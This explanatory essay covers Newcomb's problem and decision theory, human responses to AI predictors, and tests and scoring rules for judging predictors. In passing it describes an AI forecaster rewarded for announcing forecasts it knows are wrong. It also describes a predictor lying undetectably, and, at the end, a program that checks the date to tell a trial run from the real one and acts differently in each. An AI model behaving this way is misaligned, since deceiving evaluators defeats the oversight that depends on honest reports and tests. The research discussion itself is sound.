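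The most awkward fact for causal theorists is that their own reasoner would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because the binding would *cause* the predictor to expect one-boxing. With hit rates of 0.99, this raises the reasoner's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should pay up to $979,000 to be bound. If it were still unbound after the examination, it would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to call a theory rational if it advises agents to stop following it as soon as possible. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept that the theory does this and hold that rational agents may be inconsistent over time in this way.

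Whether a causal reasoner wants to bind itself depends on when the predictor collects its information. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that if the prediction is based on the subject's DNA at birth, no later commitment can influence it. A causal reasoner would then never see a point in binding itself.

### Choosing what the predictor models

The same causal reasoner would decline a chance to bind itself against smoking, because the binding would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the lesion and the predictor must differ in a way that matters to the decision. Their explanation is that only the predictor reasons about what the agent will do. They say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A functional reasoner accounts for this dependence but ignores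 mere correlation, so it takes one box and smokes.

On this view, the source of a predictor's accuracy matters as much as how high the accuracy is. Suppose a predictor reaches hit rates of 0.99 by testing for a gene that influences people's choices, without modelling anyone's reasoning. An evidential reasoner that does not know whether it has the gene would still take one box. A functional reasoner should treat the gene as it treats the lesion, and take both boxes. But a functional reasoner that has seen only the predictor's record may not know whether the predictor models its reasoning or relies on something like a gene.

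Wei Dai had already proposed a related theory, later called updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He wrote from the standpoint of an artificial agent with access to its own source code. The agent chooses an output for its input, but judges that output by its consequences in every situation it cares about, including those that the input rules out. Dai's example is a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 and adds 0.5 × *J* × $10,000 to the expected winnings, so it is the better policy whenever *J* exceeds 0.01.

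Functional decision theory has met strong resistance from philosophers. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers somebody who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face blackmail again. According to the theory, this person should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived, but he admits that he cannot prove it from premises that both sides share.

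His technical objection is harder to dismiss. A functional reasoner has to suppose that a procedure yields a different output from the one it actually yields, which is a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and regard this as the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They reply that people do something similar when they consider how a different decision would have changed other people's expectations. Schwarz asks why the agent cannot instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary claim that could be true.

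He also objects that the theory counts decisions made by others who follow it. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his own father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory favored not having children, the man would probably not exist. The man values existing, so under the theory he should have children and be miserable.

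### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit, the functional reasoner chooses differently from both of the others. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the payment, but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The table gives the expected loss from each policy, assuming the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises.

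| What the agent would do in the city | Chance that the driver leaves it behind | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1% | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 |
| Keep the money | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |

Now suppose the agent has reached the city. A causal reasoner keeps the money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential reasoner also keeps it, because it already knows how the driver acted, whereas in Newcomb's problem its choice was evidence about a box it couldn't see into. Given that it is in the city, the probability that it was rescued is 1 whether or not it pays, so *J* is zero and paying only loses it money. Even complete trust in the driver's accuracy gives neither reasoner a reason to pay.

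In the desert, though, a trusted prediction is a problem for them. If they understand themselves well enough to know that they won't pay, they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly notice. They would be glad to bind themselves to paying before they speak. A functional reasoner asks which output of its decision procedure leads to the best results, given that the driver has in effect consulted that procedure. It concludes that it should pay, and does, so it can promise honestly.

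Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box if it expects the subject to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full. An evidential reasoner takes one box when it can't see the contents and both when it can, so it would pay for a blindfold. The next table compares the three reasoners. The gene case assumes that subjects don't know whether they have the gene, and the first two cases leave the tickle defence aside.

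| Situation | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predictor models the subject's reasoning | One box | Both | One box |
| Opaque box, predictor tests for a gene | One box | Both | Both |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both | Both | One box |
| Hitchhiker, already in the city | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |

Many people think you should pay the driver in the hitchhiker story but take both boxes when they are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the story's moral tone explains the difference, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

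Whether the functional reasoner does better depends on whom one compares. Among people looking at two full boxes, those who take both leave $1,000 richer, and Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice. Among all who enter the game, those who would take one box usually end up with far more. Schwarz allows that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but he adds that which agent succeeds still depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish functional reasoners. He would rather build a causal reasoner that cares about the right things. His examples are a blackmail victim too proud to submit and a prisoner who cares about her accomplice's sentence. The idea also fits the desert case. An agent that would rather lose $1,000 than feel the shame of breaking its promise will pay for ordinary causal reasons, and it can truthfully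 say that it will.

### Two doubts that lead a causal reasoner to one box

A causal reasoner may take one box if it isn't sure that the rules are as stated. In Weber's model, the subject believes with probability *p* that the being can observe its choice and then revise the contents of the opaque box. With probability 1 − *p* the original contents, *x*, stay where they are. If the being does get to revise, it fills the box for a one-boxer and empties it for a two-boxer, because it loses by breaking its own announced rule. The expected winnings are

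one box: (1 − *p*)*x* + *pM*
both boxes: *K* + (1 − *p*)*x*.

The *x* term cancels, so taking one box is at least as good as taking both when *p* ≥ *K*/*M*, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. This equals the threshold for *J*, but it applies to the subject's suspicion that the box isn't really closed, which the subject can have without any record of past predictions. A subject that fully believes Nozick's stipulation has *p* = 0 and takes both boxes.

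Accuracy follows from this model's other assumptions, because a being that knows *p* can work out what the subject will do and so always predicts correctly. Weber adds that if *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, a being that knew nothing about individuals could predict one-boxing every time and be right in 99.9 percent of cases, which matches the usual story. But such a being would make the same prediction for everyone, so its *J* would be zero.

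In Weber's analysis, subjects who are not risk-neutral have two thresholds, one if the box starts out empty and one if it starts out full. For a subject whose utility is the square root of its money, these are about 0.032 and 0.0005 respectively, and in Weber's equilibrium it takes one box once *p* passes the lower threshold. For a risk-seeking subject, the threshold for a full box is the higher one. Between its two thresholds, this subject would take one box if the box started out empty and both if it started out full, so no definite prediction is sure to come true.

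The other doubt is whether the subject making the choice is real or simulated. If the predictor simulates the subject, then a subject pondering the boxes may be that simulation, in which case its choice causes the box to be full or empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, which credits earlier versions of the argument to Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among others, considers a subject that gives the two possibilities equal credence. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the subject is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so on average one-boxing is ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing stays ahead as long as the subject's credence that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. All of this assumes that a simulated subject cares what the real one wins.

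A less accurate predictor makes it harder to settle the subject's credence that it is the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it runs a simulation and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. This predictor has hit rates of 0.75. The subject knows it would face the choice once on heads and twice on tails. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Some would give heads and tails equal credence, which makes the probability of being the simulation 1/4. Others would give each occasion of choosing equal credence, which makes it 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $249,250 on the first figure and about $332,667 on the second, so the dispute doesn't affect the decision here.

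The paper extends the method to predictors whose behaviour depends on the subject's policy in more complicated ways, and shows that if the dependence is smooth enough, the best policy is always among those a causal reasoner can accept. There may be other acceptable policies, and the method can fail when a small change in the policy changes the predictor's behaviour abruptly. The method is least convincing for predictors that clearly run no simulation. The paper suggests that a subject might identify with any accurate prediction of itself, because the prediction behaves exactly as the subject does. That is easier to believe of a detailed model of someone's reasoning than of a guess based on age and occupation.

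In Parfit's problem, doubt about the move order gives a causal reasoner no reason to pay once it is in the city, because it has already seen the driver act. Doubt about simulation could still make it pay if the driver decided by simulating the agent's arrival, because the agent could not tell whether it had been rescued or was still in the desert and being simulated.

### What a learning agent settles on

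An agent may have no theory of choice and learn only from its rewards. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward each action brings, adjust the estimates after every trial, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy.

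In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the box as often as the policy takes one box, taking both boxes always earns 5 more on average than taking one under the same policy. A learner that starts by taking one box nearly always will usually find a full box and 5 extra on the rare trials when it takes both. Its estimate for taking both therefore rises above its estimate for taking one, and it starts to take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the gap of 5 remains. The learner can settle only on taking both boxes every time, which is the policy that earns least. The predictor knows the policy exactly throughout, but the learner never discovers that this affects its earnings.

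The proof requires the learner's estimates to become accurate for all actions, including those it has almost stopped taking. If the estimates need to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking, the policy it converges to only has to be *weakly* ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the policy takes have the same expected reward. Always taking one box is weakly ratifiable, since a learner that has stopped trying both boxes never sees the extra 5. Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem where Death waits in whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it rates highest on all but a shrinking fraction of trials can never settle on that policy.

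These results depend on a predictor that responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary problem in which rewards depend only on acts. One-boxing would then be followed by larger rewards as long as *J* exceeded *K*/*M*, and the same learner would learn to take one box.

### What people do when they hear of a prediction

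Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave 1,305 people a small version of Newcomb's problem in four online studies. In the money versions, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Participants learned that the contents of Box B depended on a prediction already made, and that nothing they did could now change them. The researchers didn't tell them how accurate the predictor was. No system actually predicted anything; in Study 1, for instance, the "AI" was a program that always put $3 in Box B. The studies can therefore show how people react to the idea of a prediction, but not how they would fare against an accurate predictor.

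Study 1 had 200 participants. Half of them heard that an AI system had predicted their choice, and saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. For the other half, a random picker wheel decided what went into Box B. In the AI group, 41 percent took one box, compared with 26 percent in the wheel group. Study 2, with 601 participants, replaced the robot with a plainer description and also compared people who first interacted with the predictor with people who did not. Those in the interactive AI group exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and attitude to risk, then told them it knew what they would do.

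| Study 2 | No interaction first | Interaction first |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictor | 45.0% took one box | 42.0% took one box |
| Random generator | 15.3% took one box | 15.3% took one box |

The conversation made no detectable difference. Pooling both studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). They assigned people to conditions at random, so the mention of AI very probably caused the increase. They also report that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7 percent if Box B was always full and by 42.9 percent if it was always empty. Both figures are calculated with the contents held fixed, as a causal reasoner would hold them. A one-boxer facing an accurate predictor would have had no such loss.

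The participants' stated beliefs don't fit well with the explanation that they trusted the AI's accuracy and calculated the evidential expected value of each choice. After choosing, but before seeing the result, people in Study 2 estimated how often out of 100 the predictor would match their choice. The average was 62.1 percent for the AI without a conversation, 62.9 percent for the AI with one, and about 50 percent for the random generator. With $1 and $3 at stake, taking one box has the higher expected value only if the predictor's accuracy is above 2/3. At 62.1 percent, one box is worth about $1.86 and both boxes about $2.14, so a typical participant who did this calculation should have taken both.

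One-boxers and two-boxers gave the AI similar accuracy ratings (*p* = 0.080 without the conversation and 0.634 with it). If the average hid a minority who believed in much higher accuracy, one-boxers should have rated the AI well above two-boxers. The question is also ambiguous for this purpose, because it asked about the choice the person had made. One-boxers therefore estimated *h1*, two-boxers estimated *h2*, and nobody gave both of the figures needed for *J*.

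Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy was not enough for one-boxing, and that one-boxers also saw their actual choice as tied to the choice they had expected to make. Their model, in which people mix evidential and causal reasoning, fit the choices only slightly better than a purely evidential model (712.95 against 716.01, where lower is better). A purely causal model scored 729.20. All of these models let people choose somewhat at random, so they allow for many one-boxers below the threshold. Because each person chose only once, the researchers had to estimate the strength of the tie between expected and actual choice for whole conditions, so the model can't explain why one participant took one box and another with the same beliefs took both.

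One participant who took one box reasoned that committing fully to Box B was the best way to maximise the return, which is close to the evidential argument. Other explanations fit neither kind of reasoning. Some participants took one box to outwit the AI: "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." That plan fails even if it fools the AI, because Box B was empty if the AI expected them to take both boxes. Roughly one person in six took one box even when a random generator had filled Box B, which suggests some gambling, confusion or distrust in every condition. At these stakes, the kind of distrust Weber describes would make one-boxing sensible only for someone who thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the contents could still change.

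Study 3 used imagined situations instead of money. Each of 303 participants read three stories, one with no predictor, one with a human expert and one with an AI. In one story, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, and it makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Declining another firm's interview is equivalent to taking one box. People made the one-box choice in 10.6 percent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI and 36.6 percent with a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The higher rate with the human expert may have little to do with accuracy, since several participants objected to an AI making such decisions at all. Because nothing depended on the answers, the study gives weaker evidence about what people would do if their choices had real consequences.

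In Study 4, 201 people played the money game five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. The program always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. One-boxing held steady in the first group. In the second, it fell to 30.6 percent by the last round, still twice the 15.3 percent observed with a random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this to mean that the effect persists even after repeated wrong predictions. That holds for people who kept taking one box and finding it empty, but those who took both saw the program predict their choice correctly.

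The program never changed its predictions, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds because more people came to do what it predicted. People's average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6 percent. Someone who took one box in every round against the program that always predicted one box saw five correct predictions and never found out that taking both boxes would have paid $4.

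## How can a predictor show that it is accurate?

Nozick's subject trusts the predictor because of its record. How much a record should count depends on what else could have produced it.

### Updating on a run of successes

Suppose a subject is sure that a predictor either is skilled, with both hit rates at 0.99, or guesses by tossing a coin. By Bayes' rule, each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of skill by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the subject initially gives skill a probability of 1 percent, that probability rises to 55 percent after seven correct predictions in a row and 90 percent after ten.

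Another possibility is that the predictor predicts "one box" for everybody. The table shows how the probabilities change if the first ten correct predictions are all about one-boxers and the eleventh is about a two-boxer.

| Explanation | At the start | After ten one-boxers | After the two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1% | 8.2% | 95.4% |
| Tosses a coin | 89% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Always says "one box" | 10% | 91.0% | 0% |

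A constant predictor, which always predicts one-boxing, would be right about all ten one-boxers, so those correct predictions are not evidence against it. They make skill more probable only because they are evidence against guessing by coin flip. Many more correctly predicted one-boxers would make skill less probable again, since a skilled predictor occasionally misses a one-boxer and the constant predictor never does. A single correctly predicted two-boxer rules out the constant predictor.

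The informativeness *J* is 0.98 for the skilled predictor and zero for the other two. The expected value of *J* is therefore about 0.08 after the ten one-boxers and 0.93 after the two-boxer. An expected value of 0.08 is enough for the usual sums, which require only 0.001. When the boxes hold $1 and $3, the subject needs to see the two-boxer.

Real records can be just as one-sided. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared experts' forecasts with the results of five replication attempts, all of which failed. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50 percent, only 39 percent of the forecasts favoured the correct outcome, so the experts were clearly too optimistic. But somebody who expected every replication to fail would have scored perfectly without knowing anything about the individual studies. Because no replication succeeded, the comparison could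 not test whether the experts would have recognised a study that does reproduce.

A long record may also contain very little evidence about one of the two choices. Suppose a predictor has correctly predicted all 1,000 one-boxers and all five two-boxers in its record. At 95 percent confidence for each hit rate, *h1* is at least 0.997, but *h2* may be as low as 0.55, because a predictor with that hit rate gets all five two-boxers right about one time in twenty. The record therefore supports a *J* of only about 0.55.

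### Records that flatter the predictor

A predictor that decides which cases to publish can produce almost any record. Someone who predicts 40 subjects' choices by tossing a coin will get 20 right on average, and can present those 20 as an unbroken run. The subject can still apply Bayes' rule if it considers how likely an unskilled predictor was to show it such a record. If the predictor publishes only successes, even an unskilled one was certain to show such a record, so the record deserves no weight.

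Luck can have the same effect without any dishonesty. If 1,024 people each predict ten choices by tossing a coin, on average one of them gets all ten right. A subject who hears only about that person, and uses the two-explanation calculation above, will wrongly put the chance of skill at 90 percent. Ten new predictions would help a great deal, because a lucky guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right.

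In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's record usually consists of what people found in the box. A conjuror who can fill or empty the box after the choice will have a perfect record for both choices without predicting anything. If the trick still works, the choice affects the contents, and even a causal reasoner has Weber's reason to take one box. If a guard now watches the box to prevent the trick, the conjuror's past successes are irrelevant.

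A predictor with real skill may also do badly on a new kind of case. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared experts in the United States with an "unskilled" benchmark forecaster. The median expert predicted the number of deaths by the end of 2020 better than the benchmark in all five surveys that included the question, but predicted the coming week's new cases worse than the benchmark in the first five surveys. Experts' predictions of new cases later improved. Similarly, a predictor that has learned how people choose when $3 is at stake may do badly when the prize is $1 million.

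### Calibration without knowledge

Many forecasters give probabilities, and a common check on them is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that someone who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that several journals had rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

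Hart's own proof uses a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who chooses each day's weather, perhaps at random, and tries to spoil the forecasts. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she would know the chance of rain each day and could announce it, so every rainmaker strategy has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. It implies that if every opposing strategy has a reply that secures a certain result, then one randomised strategy secures that result against all of them. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps her calibrated even if she doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy.

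To keep the game finite, Hart rounds the forecasts to *N* evenly spaced values. He shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/*N*. That means 1,000 days for a gap of ten percentage points and 8,000 days for a gap of five. The result also depends on the forecaster seeing each day's weather before she makes the next forecast. If she wrote all her forecasts down in advance, she could not be calibrated both when it rained every day and when it never rained.

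Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise. In their example, rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry day, while another always says 50 percent. Both are calibrated, but only the first is useful. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, where the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). This score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. An expert lowers the refinement score by giving the same forecast to days that turn out alike.

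In Newcomb's problem, Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between predictors that have forecast the same people. If 90 percent of people take one box, a predictor that gives everyone a 90 percent chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but its *J* is zero. If a population instead splits evenly, a predictor that correctly gives half the people a 70 percent chance of one-boxing and the other half a 30 percent chance has a worse Brier score, 0.21, even though its forecasts track people's choices.

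### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

A more sophisticated test than calibration does not necessarily help. Shmaya (2008), in *Many Inspections Are Manipulable*, considers an expert who forecasts each outcome after seeing the earlier ones. A test passes or rejects the expert based on the whole infinite sequence of forecasts and outcomes. A true expert knows the probabilities that govern the outcomes and announces them. A test is *manipulable* if someone who doesn't know these probabilities can draw a forecasting rule at random from a suitable distribution and be very likely to pass, whatever the outcomes are.

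The theorem applies to *Borel* tests. A test is Borel if we can build its rule for passing from conditions that each involve finitely many forecasts and outcomes, using "and", "or" and "not" to combine up to countably many conditions at a time. Any test that somebody could use in practice is Borel. If a true expert passes a Borel test with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the process, then for any δ > 0, an ignorant expert can pass it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ.

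Shmaya's proof also uses a game, in which nature chooses the outcomes and the expert wins by passing the test. If the expert knew nature's strategy, he could announce the true probabilities and would almost always pass, because the test rarely rejects a true expert. Because the game has infinitely many rounds, the proof replaces von Neumann's theorem with a 1998 theorem by Donald Martin, which covers infinite games with Borel payoffs. The proof shows that a strategy for passing exists but doesn't show how to find it.

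The theorem assumes that the test must pass true experts under every possible process and evaluates one expert at a time. It also assumes that the test uses only forecasts made along the actual history, each covering the next outcome or a limited number of outcomes ahead.

Dropping one of these assumptions may not be enough. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, suppose the tester knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information. This would be reasonable for a series of strangers choosing boxes if the tester had no information distinguishing them. Sandroni and Shmaya show that every test with a finite record is still manipulable, no matter how long the record is, but that some tests with an infinite record are not.

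### Ways of catching the ignorant

One remedy is to have the expert state probabilities for the entire future sequence before any data arrive. This also commits him to what he would have forecast after events that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found a test of this kind that an ignorant expert cannot manipulate.

Another way is to compare the predictor with a rival. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert gave to what actually happened divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose half of all subjects take one box. One expert gives a 90 percent chance to the choice she expects, and her rival always says 50 percent. Each correct prediction multiplies the ratio in her favour by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each error multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If she is right about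 18 subjects out of 20, the ratio is about 1,570 to 1.

Comparing an expert with a rival can reveal ignorance that testing the expert alone would miss. Suppose nature picks one of several processes at random. An expert who doesn't know which was picked can average over them and still forecast the combined process correctly, so a test of that expert alone has no grounds for rejection. A rival who knows which process was picked will forecast better. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that their test can identify the informed expert to any desired degree of precision within a fixed, finite time, unless the ignorant expert's forecasts happen to be close to the informed one's, in which case the mistake matters less. The test assumes that one of the two experts is informed; if both are guessing, it will favour the luckier one.

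*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) also arrives at a likelihood-ratio test for ranking two forecasters. It describes an alternative by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of the two forecasts. In Foster and Hart's example, it rained on every day for which one forecaster said 100 percent and the other said 50 percent, so the second forecaster fails this test.

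A tester who starts with a probability distribution over processes doesn't need a rival expert for comparison. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) shows that she can usually tell informed from uninformed experts by applying a likelihood test to their forecasts. The test sometimes rejects an informed expert, but it does so for processes whose probabilities she would quickly have learned anyway.

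Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, replace the test with a contract and define expertise as the ability to find things out. This suits a predictor whose skill lies in examining the subject. Their example has two outcomes, one of which has a 3/4 chance of occurring. An expert can run a study that correctly identifies the likelier outcome with probability 3/4. Suppose, for illustration, that the study costs $5, and the contract pays $46 to anyone who names an outcome and agrees to pay $100 if it occurs. Someone who considers both outcomes equally likely and cannot run the study expects to lose $4. An expert who starts with the same belief runs the study, names the outcome that the study suggests is less likely, and pays the penalty with probability 3/8. The expert's expected profit is $46 − $5 − $37.50 = $3.50.

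The contract keeps out some charlatans, but one who feels sure that A is the more likely outcome will still sign it, because he expects to pay only $25. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans regardless of their beliefs. If experts cannot learn anything after signing, such a contract doesn't deter any charlatan.

### What the theorems mean for Newcomb's predictor

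In these theorems, a true expert knows the odds, but that knowledge may not help Newcomb's subject. If people chose between the boxes by privately tossing fair coins, a true expert would say "50 percent" about each of them, and *J* would be zero. A test that requires at least 90 percent correct predictions for each choice would reject this expert. The theorems therefore don't apply to this test, and an ignorant predictor has no guaranteed way to pass it.

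A predictor that claims high hit rates thus claims more than a true expert does, and a finite record of one-off choices can support that claim. The theorems are a bigger problem for a predictor that claims only that its probabilities are right. For example, a credit bureau that gives many applicants a 60 percent chance of repaying might be calibrated only because about 60 percent of all applicants repay.

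### What a predictor gains from being right

A bank that misjudges a borrower loses its own money, so it has a reason to forecast carefully, whereas Newcomb's predictor loses nothing when it is wrong. Some predictors may also gain from an undeserved reputation for accuracy. In Brams and Kilgour's game 27, Israel benefits if Iran believes that Israel's forecasts are accurate, whether or not they are.

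Payment can supply a missing incentive. A scoring rule rewards a forecast according to what happens, and it is *strictly proper* if a forecaster whose forecasts don't affect events gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is an example. Suppose a predictor believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Its expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

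The first term is zero only if the report is honest. The second term doesn't depend on the report, but it is smaller when *q* is close to 0 or 1. A predictor paid this way therefore has a reason to seek out subjects who are easy to predict.

A predictor whose forecasts affect what people do also has a reason to make those people easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Suppose a forecast of 70 percent leaves the chance of an event at 70 percent, and any other forecast moves the chance a quarter of the way from 70 percent towards the figure announced. Announcing 70 percent is honest and has an expected penalty of 0.21. Announcing 80 percent raises the chance to 72.5 percent and lowers the expected penalty to 0.205,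 the lowest available. The predictor therefore does best by announcing a figure it knows to be wrong.

There may also be several honest forecasts. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for the 60 percent forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer 10 percent, which probably saves the bank, to 90 percent.

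Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards dishonesty in some situations, even when only one honest forecast exists. For events with two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence is limited, but the penalty for an error then has to vary enormously across the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. The researchers suggest training a predictor to match outcomes while treating those outcomes as fixed, which removes the reward for changing them.

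Newcomb's predictor cannot influence its subjects' choices as long as it keeps its prediction secret. Once it announces the prediction, its record of accuracy may be partly due to that influence. The program in Naito and Shirado's five-round study similarly became more accurate without ever changing its prediction.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) offers a later solution for cases where someone uses forecasts to decide what to do. For example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent, and one type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No single forecast can be accurate for these patients, and the one with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, so they get no extra care. The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But a lone predictor could then claim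 that extra care raises the risk, and nobody would discover the lie because the hospital would withhold the care.

Hudson proposes rewarding each of several predictors with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome raises all their scores equally, so none of them gains by steering the hospital towards it. If one predictor lies about the effect of care, a rival can report the truth, persuade the hospital to give the care and benefit from the liar's bad score. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the hospital chooses the best treatment. His main results assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

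### What a sceptical subject could ask to see

Before choosing, the subject could ask the predictor to write down a prediction for every member of a large group, seal the predictions in envelopes and leave them with someone both sides trust. The members would then choose while someone guards their boxes. The predictor could not alter its predictions, leave out its failures or adjust later predictions to fit earlier results.

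The organiser could then open some of the envelopes at random. *The Alternative Factors Leading to Replication Crisis* describes a similar check on experts who claim they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but won't reveal how. They seal each country's colour in an envelope, and the observer opens the envelopes of two neighbours. The experts then swap the colours around and the observer tries again. If one border in 100 is wrong, 500 rounds will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. A predictor could likewise show its skill without revealing its method.

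The subject should insist on seeing predictions for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The organiser could open the envelopes of ten of each, picked at random from a large group. A predictor that always writes "one box" would get only ten right. A predictor that has no information about who will choose what would have at most about one chance in a million of getting all twenty right. If few people take both boxes, the group must be larger to include ten two-boxers.

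The group should also resemble the subject in anything that could affect the choice or make it harder to predict. Its members should play for similar sums, have thought about the problem as much as the subject, and know as much about how the predictor works. Accuracy with people who had never heard of Newcomb's problem would be weak evidence of accuracy with someone who has spent weeks trying to outwit the predictor.

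The number of trials the subject needs depends on the stakes. When the boxes hold $1 and $3, 27 correct predictions out of 30 for each choice would be enough, because the estimate of *J* would be 0.8, give or take 0.15, and the threshold is 0.333. With the usual sums, it is very hard to show that a predictor is *not* accurate enough. If it were right about exactly half of 100 one-boxers and half of 100 two-boxers, *J* could lie between about −0.14 and 0.14, a range that includes the threshold of 0.001. To measure *J* to within 0.001, the subject would need about two million people of each kind.

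## How can an agent let itself be predicted by simulation?

A subject that cannot see how a predictor works has to rely on the predictor's record. If the subject is a computer program, it can instead give the predictor its code. The predictor can then simulate the choice by running the code on a description of the two boxes. One run is enough if nothing differs between that run and the real one.

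### What an exact simulation needs

The predictor needs the subject's whole decision procedure. For a program, this includes its initial memory, because a program that remembers finding an empty box last time may choose differently from a fresh copy. If the program consults a website or a human adviser before choosing, the predictor has to simulate those too.

The trial run must also have the same inputs as the real one. A program that can tell the two runs apart, perhaps by checking the date, can take one box in the trial and both boxes when the money is real.

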